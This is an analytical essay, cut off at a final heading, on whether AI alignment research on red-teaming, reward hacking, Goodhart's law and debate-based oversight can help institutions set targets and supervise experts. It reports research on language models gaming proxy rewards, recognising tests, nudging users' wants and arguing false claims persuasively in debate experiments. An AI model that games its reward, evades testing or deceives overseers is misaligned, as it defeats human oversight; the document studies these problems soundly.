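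The office can still find corruption that is common. If 10 of the 200 inspectors took every bribe, a test of 60 chosen at random would have about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. But clearing one inspector reveals little about his colleagues, whereas a test of one copy of a model applies to every identical copy. The office can dismiss an inspector who fails, but his replacement is untested, and the staff now know how the test works. The law also restricts testers, since courts in many countries can refuse to convict someone whom officials pressured into a crime.

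Companies come closest to having a red team's powers when they send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. The emails cost almost nothing and look real, and an employee who clicks on one loses only the time spent in training. Employers can therefore repeat the test every month.

A whole market is much harder to test. A bank regulator can't start a run on the banks to see which ones fail, so it uses stress tests, which calculate how much each bank would lose if, say, house prices fell by 30 percent. These tests examine the banks' accounts but don't show whether depositors would panic. Banks that expect a test can also rearrange their accounts beforehand, just as people often change their behavior when they expect a policy.

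So adversarial testing partly passes the check, and does best where the test is cheap, harmless and hard to recognise. It isn't a spillover from alignment research, though, because police forces and shops used undercover testers long before anyone tested a language model, and the term "red team" comes from military exercises. Alignment researchers could still contribute better ways to disguise a test, since AI systems sometimes recognise tests too.

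### Whether a market has an objective

Markets do worst in the table, but one organisation, the AI Objectives Institute, started from the idea that they resemble AI systems. The institute, which later built software for public deliberation, was co-founded by Peter Eckersley, previously chief computer scientist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Replying on LessWrong to a critic who had accused the institute of having a political agenda, he wrote that some of the bad outcomes of markets can be seen as "missing components of the objective function" that markets optimise. He wanted an "algorithmic approach" to deciding whether and how to add the missing incentives, and did not conclude that markets should be dismantled.

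Eckersley also thought that taxes, regulations and product labels can fail for the same reasons AI rewards do, including Goodhart's law. He believed left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they start with different estimates of how often markets fail and how often bureaucrats make things worse. The institute hoped to reduce both kinds of failure without taking sides on particular policies.

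A critic replied that a market has no place in its "source code" where anyone could set an objective, because it is a group of people who each trade for their own reasons. The critic attributed its bad outcomes to strategic interaction, in which people respond sensibly to one another but all end up worse off than they could have been. The critic added that economists already have a large literature on market and government failures, and asked how familiar the institute was with it.

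Pollution is a good test of both positions. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm, and a cement company could avoid emitting a tonne for $60. Without a tax, the company would gain nothing by spending the $60, so it pollutes. With a tax of $100 a tonne, cutting emissions is cheaper than paying the tax. The company used to maximise its profit, π, and now it maximises π − 100e, where e is the number of tonnes it emits. This looks like adding a missing term to a reward. Economic theory also gives some support to the idea that markets optimise something. Under ideal conditions, which include perfect competition and no pollution, a market reaches the same result as a planner who maximised a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with weights that generally favour those who start out richer.

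The critic's account works better when there is more than one government. Suppose ten equal countries share the harm, so that each tonne costs each country $10. A country that cuts a tonne alone pays $60 to save itself $10. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays $60 and avoids $100 of harm, so each gains $40. But a country that lets the other nine cut gains $90 and pays nothing. The tax is missing because every government has a reason to leave it to the others, and there is no equivalent of a developer who could impose it on them all. Companies and voters can also get a tax they dislike removed, whereas a model normally can't remove a penalty from its reward. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government.

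Eckersley was right that interventions can fail in the same way rewards do. If the cement company can move production abroad for $50 per tonne of emissions, it will do that rather than spend $60 on cutting them. Domestic emissions, the proxy, then fall while global emissions stay the same. A developer who found a gap like this could correct the reward and retrain the model. Closing it in a market takes legislation, such as the European Union law that now charges importers for the emissions from making goods like cement and steel.

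Adding a missing term can make things worse if the market has another flaw. A cement monopoly already produces too little in order to keep its prices high. A full carbon tax would make it produce even less, and its customers could lose more than everyone gains from cleaner air. Economists call this the problem of the second best and have studied it since the 1950s. Arthur Pigou argued for taxes of this kind in 1920. The comparison with AI rewards describes the cement company well, but so far economists have supplied both the tax and the warnings about it.

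### Whether aligning AI differs in kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, told the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in a comment that aligning one powerful AI system differs in kind from the other problems on its map. He wrote that nobody had a reasonable plan for building a very intelligent system that doesn't kill everyone. He feared that people were moving to problems that looked easier, such as cooperation inside a laboratory, and then drawing diagrams that made these seem relevant to the hard one. But he granted that work on AI governance could leave the world better placed to use a technical breakthrough if one came.

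A commenter defending the group traced the disagreement to continuity. If AI systems improve gradually, even the most powerful one will for some time be weaker than the rest of the world combined, and politics will have changed a great deal before anyone builds a superintelligence. People will then have to align a whole population of AI systems, companies and states. The commenter suggested that mathematics might help with this, as the theory of mutually assured destruction helped to prevent nuclear war. Other commenters weren't convinced. One pointed out that "continuity" combined several assumptions that could each be true or false independently. Another, who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, didn't think continuity was the real point of disagreement.

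This argument is mostly about whether studying politics helps with AI, and less about whether AI methods help with politics, because the methods in the table already exist and whether they suit a ministry depends on the ministry's power. But Yudkowsky's objection does weaken the 2020 post's suggestion of rehearsing an alignment scheme in a company. If the company fails, its owners lose their money and someone else can try again. He expects no second attempt with a superintelligence, so a scheme that worked in a company could still miss the failures that matter most to him.

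Institutions can still be controlled without these abilities. The US Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed broadly does so within the law, although nobody can copy its governors or read their minds. Statutes, public scrutiny, professional norms and its officials' concern for their reputations constrain it. An AI system that used the Fed's powers as reliably would be a considerable achievement for alignment research.

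### Powers that nobody should have

Some of the gaps in the table exist for good reason. Another commenter on *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* asked how nature aligns cells with a body or ants with an anthill, and suspected that most of the answers would be ethically and legally unacceptable for humans, since in a company they would amount to executing all the employees if the company failed.

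The secret ballot is a milder example. It prevents anyone from inspecting how a particular person voted, which an engineer might see as a loss of data. Many democracies keep votes secret even from voters' families and employers, because someone who can check a vote can also buy it or punish the voter for it. Retraining has a similar problem. Changing a model's goals wrongs nobody if, as is usually assumed, the model has no interests of its own, but a government that did the same to its critics would be committing a serious abuse.

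People can also come under pressure to change without anyone intending it. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group warns that an AI system which successfully serves a person may have a reason to make her wants more consistent, because consistent wants are easier to satisfy. Someone who wants both to quit smoking and to have a cigarette is hard to serve, and the system could make its task easier by influencing her until she wanted only one of them. The group considers this kind of pressure potentially dangerous. Managers can exert it without AI, for instance by hiring and promoting until only staff who believe in the sales target remain.

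People sometimes agree to give up some privacy for a specific purpose. Airline pilots work with a voice recorder in the cockpit, and in many countries the law limits the use of the recordings for anything other than investigating accidents. An institution that wanted to borrow a method from alignment research could negotiate in the same way for a power the method requires, but it would have to weigh what its staff gave up against the benefits.

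## Setting performance targets that are hard to game

Research on how AI systems game their rewards should be easier to transfer to institutions than methods that depend on a developer's power to inspect a model's internals or restore an earlier version, because a ministry can change a school's targets without any comparable power over the school. But people who study schools, hospitals and police forces were writing about gamed targets decades before anyone trained a language model, so alignment researchers have to add something to a large literature.

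### What managers and economists already knew

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes universities that hope for good teaching but promote professors for their research. It also describes orphanages, which existed to place children in good homes. A director's budget and prestige grew with the number of children still living there, so directors had a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr blamed such mistakes partly on managers' fondness for simple, countable standards.

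The psychologist Donald Campbell made the point more generally a year later. According to Campbell's law, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. His evidence included a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to the final test.

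Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave economists a mathematical version in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides her effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a teacher spends t hours a week on exam practice, which raises test scores, and c hours on discussion and writing, which the tests don't cover. She earns a salary of w, plus a bonus that works out at b for each hour of exam practice. Work also costs her C in tiredness and lost free time, which depends on her total hours. Her payoff is

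w + b·t − C(t + c)

If she moves an hour from discussion to exam practice, C stays the same and she gains b. She will therefore spend all her time on exam practice, however small the bonus. Without a bonus, she has no reason to favour either task and can divide her time as the school wishes.

Now suppose pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that their learning is t × c. On a flat salary the teacher willingly works 40 hours and splits them evenly, which produces 20 × 20 = 400 units of learning. If a bonus gets her to work 45 hours, all on exam practice, test scores more than double and learning falls to zero. Real teachers care about their pupils and would move fewer hours, but the model shows why an employer might reasonably not pay bonuses even for work it can measure. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus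 for one kind of work can't draw effort away from the other.

Some targets work. In the early 2000s, the English government put hospital managers under heavy pressure to shorten waits for surgery. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton, Whitnall and colleagues, 2010) found that waiting times fell, and that hospitals did not divert effort from less closely monitored care or send patients home in worse health. A useful theory would help a ministry predict whether its target will succeed like this one or fail like the one in Texarkana.

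### Four kinds of failure

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways Goodhart's law can operate into four types, and other alignment researchers have used their list ever since.

Regressional failure happens because a proxy never matches the goal exactly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player.

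In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal within the usual range but not outside it. Short hospital stays often go with good care, but a hospital that keeps shortening them will eventually send people home too ill. *Embedded Agency* treats this as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

Causal failure happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that changing one may then have no effect on the other. For instance, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but posting books to every home might do little to improve results. Adversarial failure requires someone who games the proxy on purpose, as the Texarkana contractors did.

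Manheim and Garrabrant's list of the ways targets fail is useful because each type needs a different remedy. Statisticians can correct for regressional failure by discounting extreme scores, and a ministry can detect causal failure by running a trial before it adopts the target. Discounting won't stop a contractor from preparing only for the questions on a test it has already seen. Statisticians have known about regression to the mean since the nineteenth century, and economists had studied the other types under different names. Their contribution was to put the types in one short list, which an official could use as a checklist. Nobody appears to have tested whether officials who use it set better targets.

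AI researchers usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that came from the study of institutions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist writing about the auditing of British universities, with popularizing the new version.

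### Choosing the best of 100

Regressional failure is easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose a ministry wants to find the best of 100 schools, whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The ministry can't see quality, so it uses a test score, which equals true quality plus an independent error with the same mean and variance.

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning school scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When both averages are zero, it is

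expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here both variances are 1, so on average half of the winner's score reflects quality and the rest is luck. The winner's expected quality is about 1.8. If the ministry could see quality directly, it would pick a school with a quality of about 2.5.

Better measurement narrows the gap between score and quality. If the ministry averages four tests with independent errors, the error variance falls to a quarter of a single test's. The top score is then about 2.8, and the school that earned it has an expected quality of about 2.2. Four tests by the same publisher would probably share some errors and help less.

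Luck of this kind means that winners tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but choosing from a larger pool doesn't lower the winner's expected quality. Under these assumptions, the top-scoring school out of 10,000 has an expected quality of about 2.7. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their formula. Because true performance eventually fell in their experiments, they inferred that the errors didn't fit these assumptions or that another type of failure was involved.

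Cheating can make choosing from a larger pool harmful. Suppose each school, whatever its quality, has a 2 percent chance of altering its pupils' answers. A school that does so gets a perfect score, which beats any honest one, and the ministry picks at random among perfect scores. With 10 schools, there is an 82 percent chance that nobody cheated, and the winner's expected quality is about 0.9. With 100 schools, at least one has probably cheated, and expected quality drops to about 0.2. With 1,000, the ministry's choice is effectively random.

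In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal and "strong" when it is harmful. They proved that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. This matters for institutions because a bad school may have more reason to cheat than a good one.

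The practical lesson is to investigate the highest scorers rather than rely on a test's average accuracy. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt had already done this in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searching Chicago's test results for suspicious runs of answers and sudden gains that vanished the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The theorem helps explain why such checks matter so much, but a city could adopt them without it.

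### When a target is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward, which represents the real goal. If a system can choose any mixture of behaviours, almost no useful proxy passes this test, and the exceptions are trivial, such as a reward that is the same whatever the system does.

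Leaving something out of a target may be unsafe even if everything else in it is right. Suppose an hour of cataract surgery does 3 units of good, an hour of hip surgery does 2, and an hour of counselling does 1. The ministry scores both kinds of surgery correctly but gives counselling nothing. The target still ranks the three activities in the right order, so a clinic that could do only one of them would choose well by following it.

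A real clinic can divide its time. If it spends six hours on cataracts and four on counselling, it does 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 22 units of good and scores 18 on the target. If it spends all ten hours on hips instead, its score rises from 18 to 20 while the good it does falls from 22 to 20. Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies always exist when there are only finitely many options. A ministry could therefore make a target harder to game by limiting what a clinic may choose. Holmström and Milgrom had already treated restrictions on an employee's activities as a substitute for bonuses.

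Skalse's test is probably too strict for everyday use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says reward hacking occurs only if the proxy correlates with the true goal under some baseline behaviour, and a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than that baseline. For a self-driving car, the baseline could be typical human driving. The clinic's target can pass this test, because the clinic scores highest by doing only cataract surgery, which also does the most good. A ministry would find this definition more useful, since the obvious baseline is how the clinic worked before the target was set. But the ministry would still need to measure the real benefit in at least a sample of clinics.

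### How hard to push

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as selection on a proxy becomes stronger. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. Smaller reward models learned to imitate it from its choices between pairs of answers. In the method they call best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to a question and the smaller reward model picks the one it rates highest. The gold-standard score first rose and then fell, following the formula

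R = d(a − bd)

R is the gain in the gold-standard score, and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n it is

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

This distance grows slowly with the number of answers, from about 1.2 for 10 answers to 1.9 for 100 and 3.2 for 60,000. The gain is largest when d = a/2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, for example, the best choice would be about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. With 60,000 answers, the gain would drop to about 0.66. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with 60,000.

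In this setting, penalising the model for straying too far from its normal answers had the same effect on the gold-standard score as stopping training early.

These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers, which a model can increase without improving them, didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. An inspector who closes one loophole in a target could likewise find that the gaming continues.

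Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons people have made, and K is the limit on how far the system may move from its original behaviour, measured as the square of Gao's d. The smaller of log M and K sets the ceiling. By this formula, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by only about 40 percent. The formula explained at least 97 percent of the variation in their tests when the comparisons were accurate, and about 95 percent when noise had reversed a third of them. Their tests also used a model in place of people, and the formula has not yet been tested on human preferences.

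Putting these formulas straight into a bonus scheme would be a mistake. Nobody has estimated a and b for a police force, and it isn't clear how to measure the distance between how officers work now and how they worked before a target. Economists also already knew the general lesson that strong pressure shouldn't be put on a weak measure, and their models recommend smaller bonuses when performance is hard to measure. But alignment research gives a ministry a specific curve to look for. The ministry could offer different bonuses to similar hospitals and see whether the quality of care, measured independently, peaks before the targeted figure does.

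### Proxy failure across the sciences

The broadest attempt to connect this work with other fields is *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*, published in 2023 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In it, Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza proposed that a single mechanism, which they called proxy failure, is behind Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and similar effects in machine learning, neuroscience and ecology.

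"Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails" describes a "regulator" that has a goal and rewards or selects "agents" by an imperfect proxy for it. This creates pressure on the agents to raise the proxy in ways that don't serve the goal, so the proxy becomes a worse measure of the goal. The dead rats in the title come from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An animal can also be a regulator. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail is using a proxy, and over many generations peacocks evolve bigger tails. The paper stresses that failure is often only partial. It also describes a "proxy treadmill", in which the regulator keeps changing the measure and the agents keep adapting to it.

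In their reply, *Genies, Lawyers, and Smart-Asses*, Bridgers and colleagues argued that this broad theory doesn't cover people who understand a request perfectly well and misread it on purpose. For example, an employee who has to answer every complaint within a day might send each customer an email saying "Received". Unlike a peacock, he knows what was wanted of him, so his manager can punish him for bad faith.

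Higgins and colleagues replied from psychology that making a measure easier to read and compare can make it less faithful to what it measures. This argument applies directly to ministries, which like figures that fit in a league table. But the article and these replies give a ministry shared terms and warnings, not a method it could test. Machine learning is also only one of their many examples rather than the source of the theory.

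### Paying providers for measured benefit

Some researchers want to change what markets pay for. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, a June 2025 essay by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman, proposes AI agents that buy services for many customers at once and pay providers according to how much the customers benefited.

In the essay's car repair example, the intermediary asks drivers what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good, and groups drivers with similar needs. Garages bid for a group by naming a minimum and a maximum price. The intermediary checks how the cars perform, for instance over six months or two years, and pays the garage based on the results. Garages with good results get more customers, and insurance or loans cover them while they wait for payment.

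Similar contracts already exist in aviation, where some airlines pay for the hours an aircraft can fly rather than for each repair. The institute believes these contracts work where benefits are easy to count and cheap to check, and where neither side knows much more than the other. It expects AI to extend them to benefits such as friendship or personal growth by interviewing people about their lives.

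That would make a person's account of her life the proxy, and providers would have a reason to influence it. The essay acknowledges that garages might bribe customers for false reviews. It also cites Holmström and Milgrom's point that monitoring has to be cheap, or effort will move back to what is easy to measure. A reader added that a gym can't control whether its members turn up and train. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed measuring such benefits "while resisting manipulation" as an open question. On episode 325 of The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman said that many other people were working on fraud and trust between AI agents, and that his group preferred to look for deals in which both sides gain. But a scheme that pays for reported benefit has to deal with fraud itself, because false reports directly affect who gets paid.

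The Texarkana contractors worked under this kind of contract. The US Office of Economic Opportunity tried it more widely in the 1970–71 school year, paying companies according to pupils' results in 18 school districts. The companies' pupils gained no more than similar pupils in ordinary classes.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned its own trial, which its funding page, *AI driven market alternatives for a post AGI world*, described as a test with 200 people and a budget of $20,000. A later update said that work was well under way. The June 2025 essay promised the trial for that summer, but an undated proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, placed it in the autumn. The intermediary would spend $100 for each participant on social events, and organisers would receive the money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience.

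In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute was still recruiting testers for an app that suggests activities to friends. In *Looking for testers for a Social App*, it said it would start adding contracts once the app worked well. None of the posts listed on its newsletter by April 2026 announces results. The trial may have taken place, but there is no published evidence that it did.

The planned comparison was also flawed because participants would have received $100 of someone else's money while the control group spent their own, and people may well enjoy an evening more when it is free. Giving both groups $100 would fix this. It wouldn't show how vulnerable the scheme is to fraud, since, as the institute warned on its funding page, 200 volunteers might not include the people who would exploit it.

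### Advice an institution could use

The most familiar advice is to use several measures, and alignment researchers have added a more specific idea about how to combine them. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which developers train several reward models and combine them cautiously, for example by counting only the lowest rating. This reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it. Suppose one school scores 95, 60 and 58 on three reading tests, and another scores 72, 70 and 71. Both average 71, but the lowest scores are 58 and 70, so the lowest-score rule favours the second school. In 2010 the United Nations began penalising uneven results in its Human Development Index by replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which gives less credit for one very high score. But no institution seems to have tested the lowest-score rule against an average.

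A ministry that rewards several measures can check whether they are still being gamed by tracking another that carries no reward. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, did this in a randomised trial in Kenya. Schools that offered teachers bonuses improved on the exams that determined the bonuses, but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but their attendance didn't improve.

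Hidden and rotating measures are old too, since tax offices and food inspectors have long arrived unannounced. Rotation has some of the best evidence of any advice here. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Checkpoints that moved among three roads reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent, while those that stayed on the best road had no significant effect, presumably because drivers learned to avoid them. If a school's results fall sharply whenever the test changes, its pupils probably learned the old test rather than the subject. However, staff can't improve on a secret standard or easily appeal against it.

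The idea of weakening incentives comes directly from Holmström and Milgrom. In 2016, Scotland provided a large test when it abolished a scheme that had paid family doctors for meeting quality targets. Morales, Minchin, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2023), in the *BMJ*, compared Scotland with England, which kept the payments. A year after the scheme ended, recorded performance in Scotland had fallen significantly on 12 of 16 indicators. Some doctors may have given worse care, or given the same care and recorded less of it. To tell whether weaker incentives had failed, the government would also need to know whether patients were less healthy and whether doctors had spent the freed time on something the scheme didn't measure.

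Alignment research has the most to add on early stopping. The same British scheme already capped rewards, since for many indicators it paid nothing more once a practice had treated a set share of its eligible patients, but its designers had to choose the cap by judgement. Gao's curve suggests that a cap could be chosen by experiment. A police force could raise the weight of a target in steps, survey a random sample of crime victims after each step, and stop when the survey results no longer improve. No police force or ministry appears to have done this.

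An institution that stops too late would also find it harder to recover than a developer would, because it has no saved copy to go back to. Officers who have learned to record burglaries as lost property will still know how to do it after the bonus is gone, so if the survey results keep getting worse after the force has cut the target back, the force stopped too late.

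## Supervising experts who know more than their supervisors

A minister who has to approve the design of a nuclear reactor can't follow the engineers' calculations, and if they are wrong she may not learn of it for thirty years. She has no check like the surveys of crime victims that a police chief can use to find out whether official crime figures are reliable. Judges who hear medical evidence and boards that approve large projects have the same difficulty as the minister.

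Researchers in scalable oversight work on the same problem, with an AI system as the expert. People could carry out most of their procedures without any AI, so the procedures are good candidates for use in human institutions.

### How debate works

The best-known procedure is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave more information that was true and useful. Developers train both systems on the verdicts, and one system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

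In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. The first system says Alaska and the second says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument, leaving out other considerations such as the beaches, until it reaches a point the judge can settle. A system with a better reply would have used it.

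### A school with 1,024 invoices

Suppose a contractor tells an education ministry that a new school will cost $40 million, because an identical one cost that much last year. The evidence is 1,024 invoices, far more than the minister can read. She hires two accountants, Alice to defend the figure and Bob to attack it.

Alice splits the invoices in half and gives a total for each half, say $22.5 million and $17.5 million. The minister checks that these add up to $40 million. If the $40 million total is false, at least one of the two smaller totals must be false too, and Bob has to say which. He picks the second. Alice splits those 512 invoices the same way, and Bob picks again. After ten rounds they reach a single invoice, for $310,000 of steel. The minister phones the supplier, who says the real charge was $130,000, so Bob wins. If the supplier had confirmed Alice's figure, Bob would have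 lost.

The minister has checked ten sums and made one phone call. Doubling the number of invoices would add only one round, and a million invoices would take 20. Irving and colleagues described the same method for counting prime numbers.

This method suits costs because a total is the sum of its parts. Irving and colleagues weren't sure it would work when people combine evidence in more complicated ways, such as when accident investigators weigh a driver's tiredness against a faulty signal. The method also requires Bob to know where the error is. He may be certain that $40 million is too much, because similar schools cost $30 million, but not know which invoices are false. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano met this problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could make a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could identify the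 faulty step.

If the contractor had padded every invoice by only 1 percent, Bob could pick any of them, but the minister would still have to notice that a typical bill of $39,000 was about $390 too high. And a correct total for last year's school doesn't establish what the new one will cost, since nobody has an invoice for that yet.

### What the complexity result promises

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in "polynomial time", which means roughly that longer questions don't slow it down too badly. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can deal with NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two opposing systems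 and one statement each, the first system wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is the first system's statement, y is the second system's reply, and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first system can make a statement to which no reply succeeds. Each new round extends this chain of statements and replies. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end.

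The theorem assumes that the debaters never miss an argument and the judge never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakened one assumption by describing protocols in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. Neither result covers a judge, such as a minister, who believes whatever she wants to hear. Irving and colleagues list this problem first among their reasons to worry.

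They also ran a small experiment with programs in every role. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to a third, the judge, which had to identify the digit. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, the program arguing for the correct digit won 88.9 percent of the time if its opponent had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent if the opponent could switch digits. An inquiry could also require each side to commit to its position in advance, though courts already do something similar by making each side set out its case before the trial.

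### Human debaters and human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reports the most informative experiment for institutions. At New York University, 19 people, including 12 from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the judge never saw, and each defended one of two answers to a hard question about it. They could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software. The judge could question both sides and chose when to stop.

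In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In both conditions the judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who was 90 percent sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scored about −0.25, while one who gave it only 1 percent scored about −6.7. The formula rewards judges for reporting how sure they really are. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a rule with the same purpose for weather forecasts in 1950.

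Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the two methods were equally good. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average. When the AI model GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right about equally often, in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying and rarely found useful quotations.

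The judges' mistakes suggest that a board could avoid stopping too early by hearing one more reply before deciding. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, the judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8 percent, they stopped as soon as they changed their minds. Judges were also overconfident. Those who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time.

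The comparison favours debate more than most real decisions would, because few ministers have an adviser who is wrong half the time. If an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, a minister who always believes them will be too, which is better than the 84 percent achieved with debate. On these figures, a second expert is worth hiring only if the first is wrong in more than about 16 percent of cases. The threshold would differ for other kinds of question, but debate is most useful where advisers have strong reasons to mislead.

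The study had other limits. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and the consultancies began months after the debates. Judges had no prior opinion about the stories. The experts' only advantage was having read a text, which they could quote to the judge. A reactor engineer can't convey years of training that way. Michael and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They also noted that Parrish and colleagues had found no significant benefit in earlier experiments that used the same collection of stories but only one or two turns of debate.

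### AI debaters and human judges

AI debaters improved quickly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with AI debaters and 60 percent without help.

People usually have opinions about the questions that governments face, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19. Half of its 68 judges had mainstream views and half had sceptical ones. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while with a single AI consultant it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was about 5 points,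 which could easily be chance. When a consultant argued for a false claim to a judge who had started with the right answer, it changed the judge's mind about half the time.

The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human participants and gave the debaters no hidden text. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With consultancy, the share barely changed, going from 51 to 49 percent.

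Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so these judges did only slightly better than chance after a debate. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could be chance. Carro and colleagues also recalculated their results as if small groups of judges had voted after the debate, with more weight for confident votes. This raised group accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Groups that discussed the debate gained nothing from doing so. A board might therefore do better to vote before its members talk, although the voting result came from regrouping existing answers and needs to be tested in its own experiment.

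Debate helped most when debaters could quote a text that the judge trusted and couldn't otherwise see. Carro and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier work, where AI judges with no information hidden from them did not consistently do better with debate than alone. Debate therefore looks more promising for disputes over documents, such as the one about the school, than for disputes over professional judgement.

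A wide gap in ability also makes supervision harder. Engels and colleagues (2025) had AI systems of different strengths play four oversight games, including debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in these games debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but that every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Splitting a task among many workers

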